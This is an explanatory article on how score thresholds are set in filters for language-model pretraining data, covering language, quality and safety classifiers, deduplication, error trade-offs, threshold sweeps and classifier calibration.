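# Thresholds in training-data filters: how they are set and how much they matter

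## What is a filtering threshold, and what changes when it moves?

Large language models learn mostly from web pages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. Before pretraining, developers run every page through a series of filters. Most of these filters give the page a score, and the threshold is the score at which a filter switches from keeping pages to removing them. Quality filters remove poor text to raise a model's general ability, while safety filters remove harmful material, such as toxic text or dangerous technical knowledge.

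The raw pages usually come from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has been copying the public web since 2007, and most of them are never used to train a model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pipeline that started with 252.6 billion documents. Rules and a language filter left 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original number.

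### One page on its way through the pipeline

An imaginary forum thread discusses how to get mould off a bathroom wall. One reply warns against mixing bleach with ammonia and explains what gas the mixture produces. Another swears at the person who asked.

The first step is text extraction, in which software strips out the page's code, menus and adverts and keeps the thread. This step has no threshold, but it determines the text that every later filter scores. A rule that counts short lines will give the thread a much worse score if forty navigation links are still attached to it. Developers can use the plain text that Common Crawl supplies or run their own extractor on the raw pages. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, a testbed for comparing training datasets, found that this choice affects the finished model's performance. On a set of 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and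 100 is perfect, models trained on Common Crawl's text averaged 20.7, while those trained on text from two dedicated extractors averaged 24.1 and 24.5.

Next, a language classifier gives the thread a score between 0 and 1 for being English. Ettinger and colleagues set the threshold at 0.65. *MAP-Neo* (2024), which describes a bilingual model series, reports a threshold of 0.8 for English, and *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports 0.87 for Portuguese. The Portuguese threshold is for a different classifier, so it isn't necessarily the strictest.

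Hand-written rules about the surface of the text come next. *MAP-Neo* requires each document to have a mean word length between 3 and 10, between 50 and 10,000 words, and at least two stop words (very common words such as "the"). Each of these numbers is a threshold, and rules like these remove a large share of documents. In Ettinger and colleagues' pipeline, the limits on length removed 40% of the original documents and the limits on symbols another 22%. The language filter removed only 2.4%, probably in part because it ran late, after other rules had already caught many foreign-language pages. The developers of the Falcon models caution in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) that rules that suit English can remove too much in other languages.

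The swearing reply matters if the pipeline includes a list of forbidden words. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues recount in *The FineWeb Datasets* that the older dataset C4 drops any page containing even one listed word. This threshold of one would remove the whole thread, while a limit on the share of listed words would probably keep it. Some pipelines still use word lists, including the one for a German phone model in *From Data to Device* (2026).

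Deduplication compares the thread with other pages, since websites often copy each other. Here the score is a similarity, and the chance that two pages count as duplicates rises gradually around the threshold. *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's account of building the dataset of that name, describes a common method. Software computes 112 short fingerprints of each page, in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if any whole group matches. For two pages with similarity *s*, one fingerprint matches with probability *s* and a group of eight with probability *s*⁸, so the chance that at least one group matches is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. The target is 75% similarity, but the method catches 56% of pairs that are 70% similar, 77% of pairs that are 75% similar, and 98.8% of pairs that are 85% similar.

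A quality classifier then scores the thread on how closely it resembles text the developers consider good, and a safety classifier scores it for harm. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, describes toxicity filters that act on whole documents and on parts of them, so such a filter could cut the swearing reply and leave the advice. According to *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), the classifier behind that step was trained on a public collection of toxic comments. The newer pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) has a dedicated sensitive-content classifier built on BERT, a small language model. A filter for dangerous chemistry might flag the bleach warning, even though it is arguably the most useful text on the page.

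A filter is "stricter" when it removes more data, which means a higher threshold for a quality score and a lower one for a harm score.

### Where the scores come from

A hand-written rule takes the least compute of any scorer and is the easiest to inspect. It needs no training data, but it can only measure features that can be counted.

The second common approach is to train a classifier on examples, as Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) describe in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. Developers collect a small set of good documents and a sample of ordinary ones, and software turns each document into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then train a simple statistical model to tell the two sets apart. The model's output for each page in the crawl, a number between 0 and 1, is that page's quality score. Many pipelines use fastText, a fast classifier that works from words and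 short runs of words. Li and colleagues trained their fastText classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them ordinary web text. The good half came from a set of instructions with answers and from well-rated posts in a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

The choice of good examples matters a lot. Li and colleagues always kept the best-scoring 10% of pages, but when they replaced their good examples with Wikipedia articles, the resulting model's average score fell from 41.0 to 35.7. So "the top 10%" means very little unless one knows which examples the filter used to score the pages.

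A small model can also learn to imitate a large model's ratings. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3, a large language model, rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small model on 410,000 of those ratings and used the rest to test it. The small model then scored a dataset of 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 hours of computing on H100 processors. Rating the whole dataset with the large model would have taken far more computing.

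Small scorers also differ in speed. In a timing test in *FLUX* (2026), which describes a more recent pipeline, fastText classified 100 billion tokens in 30 minutes, while a BERT model with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) took 1,290 minutes.

### Absolute and percentile thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed score, such as 0.65 for English or 3 out of 5 for educational value. A percentile threshold fixes the share of data to keep, such as the top 10% by score. Nait Saada and colleagues explain that developers apply a percentile threshold by scoring a sample of the pages and finding the cutoff score that keeps the desired share.

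Once computed, a percentile threshold therefore becomes an absolute one, which can look odd. *FLUX* gives the operating threshold of Li and colleagues' filter as 0.018112, so a page can score below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and still count as among the best. A threshold this low can still be strict, because a classifier's score need not be the probability that a page is good. Scores can be read as probabilities only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of documents scored 0.8 belong to the target category.

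The two kinds of threshold behave differently when the data changes. If next year's crawl contains more spam, an absolute threshold keeps a smaller share of the crawl, while a percentile threshold keeps the same share by letting in worse pages. The effect of a percentile threshold also depends on which pages are ranked together. Ettinger and colleagues rank pages separately within 24 topics and discard the lowest 40% in each, so the mould thread would be ranked against other pages on its own subject and not against physics lectures.

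A filter's retention rate is the share of data it keeps, measured in either documents or tokens. The rate means little unless the unit is given. For example, one of Ettinger and colleagues' deduplication steps cut repeated passages out of pages, which removed 14% of the text but only lowered the number of documents from 9.8 billion to 9.7 billion.

### What each kind of error costs

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are harmful. The base rate, the share of the data that falls in the target category, is 1%. The developer tries two thresholds on the same safety classifier.

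| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 9,500 | 6,000 |
| Harmful documents left in | 500 | 4,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 49,500 | 1,980 |
| Precision | 16% | 75% |
| Recall | 95% | 60% |
| F1 score | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Retention rate (documents) | 94.1% | 99.2% |

Precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the target category. Recall is the share of documents in the target category that the filter flags. Five of every six documents that the strict threshold removes are harmless, while the lenient threshold lets four of every ten harmful documents into the training data.

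Choosing between the two thresholds requires some view of how bad each kind of error is. Moving from the lenient threshold to the strict one removes another 3,500 harmful documents and another 47,520 harmless ones, or between 13 and 14 harmless documents for each harmful one. That is probably a bad trade if the harmful documents are insults and the harmless ones are scarce, but it seems a good one if the harmful documents are instructions for making a pathogen and the harmless ones are ordinary web pages.

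The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and developers often pick the threshold that maximises it. In this example, the lenient threshold has a much higher F1 score. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and nobody has argued that the two errors here are equally bad. Developers who maximise F1 are therefore deciding how much each error matters without having considered the question.

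The strict threshold has low precision mostly because harmful documents are rare. It wrongly flags only 5% of harmless documents, but there are 99 harmless documents for every harmful one. If 10% of the documents were harmful, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of about 68%, and if 0.1% were harmful, about 2%. A developer who measures precision on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless will therefore learn almost nothing about precision on the open web.

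Real classifiers make errors on this scale. Ettinger and colleagues tested their topic classifier on 20,000 held-out documents. For the topic "Adult Content", its precision was 0.894 and its recall was 0.575. They used the labels to sort pages by topic, but if the same classifier had been used as a safety filter, it would have missed more than two-fifths of the adult pages.

Such figures can mislead readers for two reasons. Quality filters usually flag good text, so the flagged documents are the ones that stay. All of these measures also depend on which answers count as correct. Penedo and colleagues report an F1 score of 82% for their educational filter at a threshold of 3, but they used Llama 3's ratings as the correct answers, so the score measures agreement with Llama 3, including its mistakes.

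### Testing a threshold by training models

Precision and recall describe the filter, but measuring how a threshold affects a model requires training models. In a data ablation, researchers train otherwise identical models on differently filtered data and compare them. Penedo and colleagues kept the architecture, model size and number of training tokens the same. They trained two models on each version of the data, with different random samples and initial weights, to average out some of the random variation. A threshold sweep is a data ablation that compares several thresholds of one filter.

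Holding the number of training tokens equal makes the comparison fair, but it also hides how much text each filter leaves. A very strict filter may leave too little for a full training run, and a test too short to use up the data won't reveal the shortage.

Comparing thresholds by training a model at each one takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues tested three percentile thresholds, keeping the top 10%, 15% and 20% of pages, on models with about 7 billion parameters. They estimate that each run at that size takes 3,700 H100-hours, so the comparison needed about 11,000. The same kind of test on a model with 400 million parameters takes 26 H100-hours a run.

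Small models predict the results of larger ones fairly well, within limits. Across ten methods of preparing data, Li and colleagues found that scores at 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 400 million and 0.98 with scores at 3 billion. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets. By ranking the datasets with models of 150 million parameters, they could identify the better of two datasets at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time. They also found that scores from repeat runs on the same data, differing only in random starting point and data order, could have a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. Two neighbouring thresholds of one filter keep mostly the same documents, so the difference in their scores may well be smaller than that noise.

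Almost no developer can afford to compare thresholds by training full-size models. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, used 512 H100 chips for about nine and a half days and then 1,024 for 35 days. That comes to roughly 977,000 H100-hours, or nearly $2 million at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. Training such a model at each of five thresholds would cost close to $10 million, and four of the models would go unused. By comparison, Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 test models in a total of about 80,000 H100-hours. Developers therefore choose thresholds using small models and apply them to larger ones. *FLUX*, for example, ran its threshold sweep at 530 million parameters and used the winning pair of thresholds for a model of 3 billion.

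## How do dataset builders pick thresholds for quality filters?

Dataset builders take many of their thresholds from earlier datasets. They set others by looking at the data or by deciding how much text they want to keep. They test only some of these thresholds by training models. Several recent pipelines have no single threshold.

### Inherited thresholds

Penedo and colleagues took their first thresholds for the FineWeb dataset from earlier datasets. They kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English, as the Falcon developers had done, and then applied rules from MassiveText, the dataset DeepMind built for its Gopher model, with their original thresholds. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes these rules. For example, a page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, and no more than 90% of its lines may start with a bullet point. Other rules limit repetition. Repeated five-word sequences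 may make up at most 15% of a page's characters, and the limit falls by one percentage point for each extra word, down to 10% for ten-word sequences. This regular pattern suggests that somebody chose the numbers by judgement.

DeepMind tested the rules only as a group. Its researchers trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 5-gigabyte samples from successive stages of processing, and adding the quality rules greatly improved the models' predictions on other text. This is good evidence that such rules help, but it doesn't show whether 90% is a better limit on bullet points than 70%. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, whose pipeline adopted the same rules, explains that such questions are hard to settle because most rules have no agreed answer about which pages to remove, and changing one rule may move benchmark scores too little to measure.

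These defaults can remove a lot of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that on a raw pool of web pages, the MassiveText rule requiring two English stop words leaves 50.4% of the tokens, and the repetition rules on their own leave 45.3%. Much of what the stop-word rule removes is probably text in other languages.

The English threshold has a similar history. *CCNet* (2019), an early pipeline for extracting text in many languages from Common Crawl, kept pages whose most likely language scored above 0.5. The Falcon developers used CCNet's classifier but raised the threshold to 0.65, explaining only that pages below it usually contain no natural text. For NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC* dataset, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) used a threshold of 0.3 with a classifier of the same family. They acknowledge that they didn't test every step and that their language identification could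 probably be better.

A language threshold is also hard to interpret without knowing which classifier produced the scores. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how filters treat web pages on which people describe themselves, found that fastText's English scores were spread across a range, while other language classifiers mostly gave very high or very low scores. Two of them produced so many ties that the researchers could not use separate thresholds for the top 10% and the bottom 10% of pages.

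*FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to more than 1,000 other languages, describes a much more thorough test. For nine languages, the researchers trained models at a series of language thresholds, each removing another 5% of the data. Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8, and Swahili at around 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the Swahili data. The researchers then adopted a formula that fits most of the nine languages. It sets the threshold one standard deviation below the median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. A language with a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.15 would get a threshold of 0.80. English was not one of the nine, so the experiment did not test the 0.65 threshold for English.

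The same team compared the unchanged English thresholds for the rules with four ways of adapting them to another language. One method sets each threshold so that the rule removes the same share of text in the other language as it does in English. Another sets it so that the rule removes exactly 10% of a reference text such as Wikipedia. The team trained 207 models for the comparison, each on 29 billion tokens. Adapted thresholds gave the best results for all three groups of rules, though a different method worked best for each group.

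Builders of single-language datasets often adjust existing thresholds by hand. *Mangosteen* (2025) describes changing some of the MassiveText thresholds to suit its Thai corpus. *The German Commons* (2025), on a corpus of openly licensed German text, lists a 70% limit on bullet-point lines and a minimum of six stop words. It also narrows the allowed mean word length from 3–10 characters to 4.8–7.3, but keeps the original limits on hash symbols and ellipses.

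Su and colleagues found that inherited rules can discard good text even in English. A conventional set of rules, together with an older model-based filter, removed 18.1% of the tokens that FineWeb's educational classifier labeled high-quality. The team then trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. Exempting high-quality text from the filters raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, from 54.1 to 57.5, but lowered the average on other tests from 60.9 to 60.6. The benchmark evidence is mixed, but the exemption also saves scarce text, and the team adopted it.

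### Comparing better data with worse data

Penedo and colleagues also chose some thresholds of their own, using a method that needed a better and a worse dataset from the same source. They had produced such a pair by accident. They had first tried removing duplicates across all 96 crawls together, working from the newest to the oldest, and one crawl from 2013 lost about 90% of its text. The 31 billion tokens that remained were worse training data than the removed text, with more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords. These tokens served as the worse dataset, and the same crawl deduplicated on its own served as the better one.

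Hugging Face measured more than 50 properties of the pages in two versions of a dataset, one better than the other. The team picked the properties whose distributions differed most, drew a histogram for each version, and chose thresholds by eye. One property was the share of a page's lines that end in punctuation. The worse version had many more pages with a share below 0.12, so 0.12 became a candidate threshold. The pages below it included many that were short lists or had only layout text, such as "Home" and "Sign up".

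This process produced 16 candidate rules (Hugging Face's own account counts 17), which cover only eight different properties. The team tested them by training models on 28 billion tokens from a 2019 crawl. The dataset's supplement, *FineWeb Datasheet*, lists the results, including these:

| Condition for keeping a page | Average score | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 12% of lines end in punctuation | 42.85 | 10.14% |
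| At most 1% of characters are in duplicated lines | 42.78 | 12.47% |
| At most 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters | 42.65 | 3.37% |
| At least 5 words per line on average | 42.39 | 0.83% |
| At least 7 words per line on average | 42.56 | 2.32% |
| At least 9 words per line on average | 42.27 | 4.47% |
| Average line length of at least 56 | 42.12 | 6.48% |
| The same, but removing only half of the pages that fail | 42.93 | 3.24% |

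Penedo and colleagues kept the first three rules, which together removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about one point. The older C4 dataset has a rule that deletes every line without closing punctuation. This rule raised the score more than any other single C4 rule, but the team rejected it because it removed about 30% of tokens.

The evidence for the three rules together is better than the evidence for any one threshold. All 16 candidates scored between 42.03 and 42.93. Scores varied enough between Magnusson and colleagues' repeat runs, though on different tests, that a spread of 0.9 points could easily be mostly noise. The team didn't keep the highest-scoring rule, which removes half of the pages with short lines. Removing all of those pages scored 0.8 points lower. Removing half may really be better, but chance seems at least as likely an explanation. The combined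 rules, however, also improved results in a longer run of 350 billion tokens.

Even the value of one chosen threshold is unclear. The main paper gives the limit on characters in duplicated lines as 10%, while the supplement gives 1%, and both report that the rule removes 12.47% of tokens. The lower number is probably correct, because Hugging Face reports that duplicated lines held only about 0.5% of characters on average in two older crawls. If an eighth of the text came from pages above the 10% limit, the average would probably be more than twice that.

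### A rating scale and a threshold sweep

FineWeb-Edu is a smaller version of FineWeb that contains only educational pages. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate pages out of 5 and told it what each point means. A page earns its second point if it touches on educational matters but is superficial or disorganised, and its third if it is suitable for teaching and introduces ideas from the school curriculum. A threshold of 3 therefore corresponds to a written description of a page, unlike a threshold of 0.12.

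To choose the threshold, the team trained models on pages with minimum scores of 2, 3 and 4, and compared them with a model trained on unfiltered FineWeb. A minimum of 3 gave the best average score. According to Hugging Face, a higher minimum improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but greatly lowered scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and PIQA, which tests physical common sense. The best threshold therefore depends on how the tests are weighted, and a developer who cared only about exam questions might have preferred 4. In a longer run of 350 billion tokens, the threshold of 3 raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, which consists of school science questions, from 46% to 57%, but slightly lowered the score on HellaSwag.

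The classifier had an F1 score of 82%, which measures its agreement with Llama 3. Penedo and colleagues used F1 to choose between versions of the classifier during training, not to set the threshold.

A minimum classifier score of 3 removed 92% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens, while a minimum of 2 left 5.4 trillion, about four times as many. Hugging Face released both versions because the larger one also performed well. The team tested no threshold between 2 and 3 because it had rounded the scores to whole numbers.

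FineWeb-Edu rounds its classifier's scores before applying the threshold of 3. Under ordinary rounding, a score of 2.6 becomes a 3 and the page stays, so the threshold on the raw score is about 2.5, or about 1.5 for the looser version. Anyone who keeps only pages with a raw score of at least 3 will get a stricter filter than FineWeb-Edu's.

Some later pipelines use finer steps. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on training small models with little data, sets a separate threshold for each source of text and raises it as training goes on. For one collection of educational web pages, the minimum rises from 2.75 in the first stage to 3.2 in the second. FineWeb-Edu's rounding would not have distinguished these two values. For a collection of mathematical text, the minimum rises from 3.7 to 4.1 and then 4.25, while for text from PDFs it starts at 1.75.

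Reading samples of the pages is an alternative that takes fewer resources. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) describes adding three quality scores into a total between 0 and 15. The researchers read pages at different totals, found that most of those below 4 were poorly written, and removed them before a more elaborate selection step. Reading can identify obviously bad pages, but it's much less likely to show whether a model would learn more from pages that score 9 or from pages that score 11.

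### Deciding how much to keep

Many builders choose what share of the data to keep and let that determine the threshold. In an early example, *CCNet* trained a simple language model on Wikipedia for each language and measured how well it predicted each web page. It then split the pages into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail, so each language got its own pair of thresholds. Later builders have often kept a smaller share, such as the top 10% that Li and colleagues chose.

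Whether the share of data kept is measured in documents or tokens can matter a lot. If the best 100 of 1,000 pages have 2,000 tokens each and the other 900 have 500 each, the top 10% of pages contain 31% of the tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes keeping the top 10% of tokens so that a scoring method doesn't get more data simply because it favours long pages.

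Keeping a fixed share of the data can also leave too little text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports test runs of 103 billion tokens in several languages, in which the models generally saw each token at most twice. For Arabic, however, the researchers had to copy the data ten times over when they kept 10% of it, and five times when they kept 20%.

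Other builders start from the number of tokens they need. For IBM's *GneissWeb* dataset, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) began with FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens and looked for the combination of filters that gave the best benchmark scores while keeping at least 10 trillion. They wanted enough text for the long first stage of pretraining. Models trained on the result scored an average of 2.73 points higher across 11 benchmarks than models trained on FineWeb.

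One dataset team varied its filter thresholds by topic. One of its filters uses a readability formula, which adds the number of words to the number of words with three letters or fewer and divides the total by the number of sentences. A passage of 100 words, 30 of them short, in five sentences scores 26, and a higher score means harder reading. Pages about science, education, technology and medicine had a different spread of scores from other pages and tended to be harder to read, so a single threshold would have removed good technical writing for being difficult.

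*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold entirely by the budget. It groups similar pages and has a large language model rate a random sample from each group. The basic version has two thresholds for the share of good pages in a sample. It keeps the whole group if the share is above the higher threshold, discards it if the share is below the lower one, and otherwise splits it into smaller groups for another round of rating.

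With this design, the share of good pages in the discarded data is at most α + √(ln(1.3*K*/δ)/*N*), with probability at least 1 − δ. Here α is the highest share of good pages at which the method still discards a group, *K* is the final number of groups, and *N* is the number of pages sampled from each. For 1,000 groups, 1,000 sampled pages per group and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 0.10. The guarantee assumes that the large model's ratings are correct.

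In their experiments, Busa-Fekete and colleagues ranked the pages by score and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 172 billion tokens. Their deduplicated copy of FineWeb contained 4.13 trillion, so they kept about 4% of the tokens. If they had kept twice as many tokens, the same scores would have given a lower threshold.

### Sampling by score

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, used a random threshold instead of a fixed one. A classifier scored each web page between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to a collection of books, Wikipedia articles and pages that Reddit users had linked to. For each page, the filter then drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small numbers and occasionally a large one. It kept the page if that number was greater than 1 minus the page's score.

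The paper gives the rule as a line of code. The function in that line draws numbers from zero upwards, and a draw exceeds *x* with probability (1 + *x*)^−α. (In the textbook form of the distribution, the numbers start at 1, and the rule would keep practically every page.) Brown and colleagues set α to 9, so a page with score *s* is kept with probability (2 − *s*)⁻⁹. This is about 0.2% for a score of 0, 2.6% for 0.5, and 42% for 0.9, and it reaches 100% only for a perfect score.

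Low-scoring pages can still make up a good part of the filtered data because there are so many of them. If a crawl had 900,000 pages with a score of 0 and 10,000 with a score of 0.9, about 1,760 of the first group and 4,240 of the second would survive. Almost 30% of the remaining pages would have the lowest possible score. Brown and colleagues wanted to keep some low-scoring pages so that the data would include pages unlike their examples of good text. A classifier trained to recognize text like Wikipedia's may give a low score to a good page of dialogue, and sampling gives that page a small chance of being kept.

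They chose 9 so that the scores of the surviving pages would be distributed like those of WebText, the collection of Reddit-linked pages. This makes the filtered crawl resemble WebText by the classifier's measure, but doesn't establish that 9 produces the best training data. The comparison they mention is between filtered and unfiltered data, which doesn't test whether another value would work better.

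Other builders adopted the rule with different settings. *The Pile* (2021), which documents an open dataset from many sources, reports a value of 3, which the builders chose because it reduced the crawl to the size they needed. With their classifier, a value of 3 kept 23.9% of the data, and a value of 9 would have kept 6.0%. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, puts GPT-3's retention rate at only about 1.3%. Deduplication may explain some of the gap, but the two classifiers also seem likely to have produced quite different scores. The same value can therefore produce a stricter or looser filter, depending on the classifier.

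Gao tested six values between 1 and 8 on models with 1.3 billion parameters. On most tasks with a clear trend, accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter, and the turning point varied by task. Gao does not expect the best value to carry over to other tasks, classifiers or datasets.

Sampling by quality has since returned in other forms. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes Power Sampling, which takes page quality into account when drawing the training data. When the researchers replaced it with uniform sampling, the model's performance visibly dropped.

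### Sorting pages into quality buckets

Builders who use several classifiers need a way to combine the scores. *FLUX* describes setting thresholds on two classifiers jointly. Su and colleagues instead combined the scores of three classifiers into a single grade. Two of these classifiers rate educational value and were trained on ratings from two different large models. The third is the fastText classifier of Li and colleagues, which gives high scores to text that resembles helpful answers and explanations.

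Each of the three classifiers ranks all the pages, and its ranking is divided into 20 equal buckets, numbered 0 to 19 from lowest to highest. Ranks are used because a score of 0.7 from one classifier may mean something quite different from a 0.7 from another. A page's final bucket is the highest of its three buckets, so a page in the top 5% for any one classifier goes into bucket 19.

Taking the highest number makes the top bucket larger. If the three classifiers agreed perfectly, bucket 19 would hold 5% of pages, and if their rankings were unrelated, it would hold about 14%. It actually holds 12.6% of tokens. Tokens and pages are different units, but the figure suggests that the classifiers disagree a lot about which pages are best. Su and colleagues compared FineWeb's educational classifier with Li and colleagues' classifier on one crawl. The two agreed on only 10.1% of the pages that at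 least one of them counted as high-quality.

The team then tested how useful each bucket is for training by using annealing, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, more selected mixture of data. For each bucket, they took a model with 8 billion parameters that was 70% of the way through its training and trained it on another 50 billion tokens, 34% from that bucket and 66% from the usual mixture. Testing all 20 buckets takes a trillion tokens of training, no more than one of the team's ordinary test runs. They then merged the buckets into five grades based on average results on nine tasks.

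| Buckets | Grade | Share of tokens | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | Low | 9% | 0.40 trillion tokens |
| 7 to 11 | Medium-low | 20% | 0.89 trillion tokens |
| 12 to 17 | Medium | 46% | 2.02 trillion tokens |
| 18 | Medium-high | 12% | 0.50 trillion tokens |
| 19 | High | 13% | 0.55 trillion tokens |

The boundaries between these grades are still thresholds, but a page with a low grade is no longer removed. The five grades together contain about 4.4 trillion tokens, which is all the original text in the published dataset. Su and colleagues used a language model to rewrite low-grade pages in the style of Wikipedia and to turn high-grade pages into questions and answers, summaries and lists of facts. Anyone training on the dataset can decide how much of each grade to include.

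In a test on 13 crawls, the combined classifiers labelled 25% of tokens as high-quality, compared with 8% to 14% for single classifiers. Models trained on the larger selection scored 59.4 on average, compared with 58.0 to 59.0 for those trained on the single classifiers' selections. The gain in score is small enough that it could be noise, but the gain in quantity is much more convincing because it came with no visible loss of performance. Su and colleagues tried only one way of forming the buckets because of limited time and resources, so other groupings might work better, especially near the top of the scale.

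The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows Olmo 3 in dividing web text into 20 quality tiers and setting how often the model sees each tier. A classifier used this way has to rank pages reliably over the whole range of scores, whereas a filter with one threshold only needs to rank them correctly near that threshold.

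## Can a classifier's score be read as a probability?

A classifier's score usually can't be read as a probability. Most quality classifiers give each page a score between 0 and 1, but a page that scores 0.9 can have far less than a 90% chance of being good, mainly because of how developers train these classifiers. Whether this matters depends on how developers use the scores.

### Measuring and repairing calibration

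A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. To check this, the developer takes labelled pages that were not used in training, sorts them into bins by score, and plots the share of pages in each bin that belong to the category against the bin's average score. On this chart, called a reliability diagram, a calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high.

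The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to small, fast classifiers, gives the formula as ECE = Σ (*n*_b/*N*) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|. Here *n*_b is the number of examples in bin b, *N* is the total, conf(b) is the average score in the bin, and acc(b) is the observed accuracy, which for a filter is the share of the bin's pages that are in the category. Suppose 800 of 1,000 test pages have an average score of 0.10 and 5% are in the category, while the other 200 average 0.80 and 50% are in the category. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10.

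A classifier can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If it gave every page the base rate as its score, its ECE would be zero, but it couldn't distinguish between pages. The ECE also depends mostly on the bins with the most scores. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), a study of models that detect mistakes in medical reports, found that for all but one model, 80% to 98% of scores fell in the lowest and highest bins, so the ECE largely measured whether extreme scores were right.

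This would be a serious problem for web filters, whose scores mostly lie near zero. If 95% of pages had scores off by half a percentage point and the other 5% had scores off by 50 points, the ECE would be about 0.03. The radiology researchers describe models with an ECE of that size as well calibrated.

Repairs adjust the scores without changing the classifier. Platt scaling takes the log-odds of each score *s*, which is the logarithm of *s*/(1 − *s*), then multiplies it by one constant and adds another. Both constants are fitted to labelled examples. Temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by a constant, which makes scores more or less extreme but leaves 0.5 unchanged. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises, so it can correct a curve of almost any rising shape. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends Platt scaling for a shifted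 or tilted curve and notes that isotonic regression typically needs more than 1,000 examples. It also warns that measuring the ECE on the examples used for the repair makes the result look too good.

The choice of recalibration method can matter a lot. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compares methods for language models that rate texts, fitting each method to 1,000 examples. On a task about emotional arousal, DeepSeek-R1-7B's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.464. Platt scaling lowered this to 0.020 and isotonic regression to 0.019, but temperature scaling only lowered it to 0.398. Temperature scaling probably did worse because nearly all the scores were too high, and it can't shift them all down together.

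### What balanced training does to a score

Developers usually train a quality classifier on equal numbers of good and ordinary documents. Li and colleagues did this for their fastText classifier, as did Emami Gohari and colleagues for one of theirs. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) used up to 80,000 good examples per language and as many random web pages.

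Balancing the good and bad training examples prevents a classifier from achieving high accuracy just by rejecting every page. If only 1% of the examples were good, rejecting everything would be right 99% of the time. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), two classifiers for Arabic text had high accuracy on one test set but an F1 score of 0, because they correctly identified none of the good pages. The drawback of balancing is that the scores then apply to an imaginary web in which half of all pages are good.

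The effect is easy to derive. Let *p*_good(*x*) be how common documents like *x* are among the good examples, and *p*_ordinary(*x*) how common they are among the ordinary ones. As Nait Saada and colleagues explain, an ideal classifier trained on balanced data gives the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*_good(*x*) / (*p*_good(*x*) + *p*_ordinary(*x*)).

Dividing the top and bottom by *p*_ordinary(*x*) gives *s* = *r*/(*r* + 1), where *r* is the likelihood ratio *p*_good(*x*)/*p*_ordinary(*x*). A score of 0.9 means *r* is 9, so documents like *x* are nine times as common among the good examples as among the ordinary ones. The formula doesn't include the base rate, so the score can't be the probability that a page from the crawl is good.

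By Bayes' rule, if the base rate is π, the odds that a page is good are *r* × π/(1 − π). Suppose 1% of the crawl is good. In a balanced sample, the pages scored 0.9 include nine good ones for every ordinary one. In the crawl, ordinary pages are 99 times as common as good ones, so the pages scored 0.9 include nine good ones for every 99 ordinary ones. The chance that such a page is good is 9/108, or about 8%. For a 50% chance, *r* must be 99, which requires a score of 0.99.

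| Score from balanced training | Chance of being good if 10% of the crawl is good | If 1% is good | If 0.1% is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

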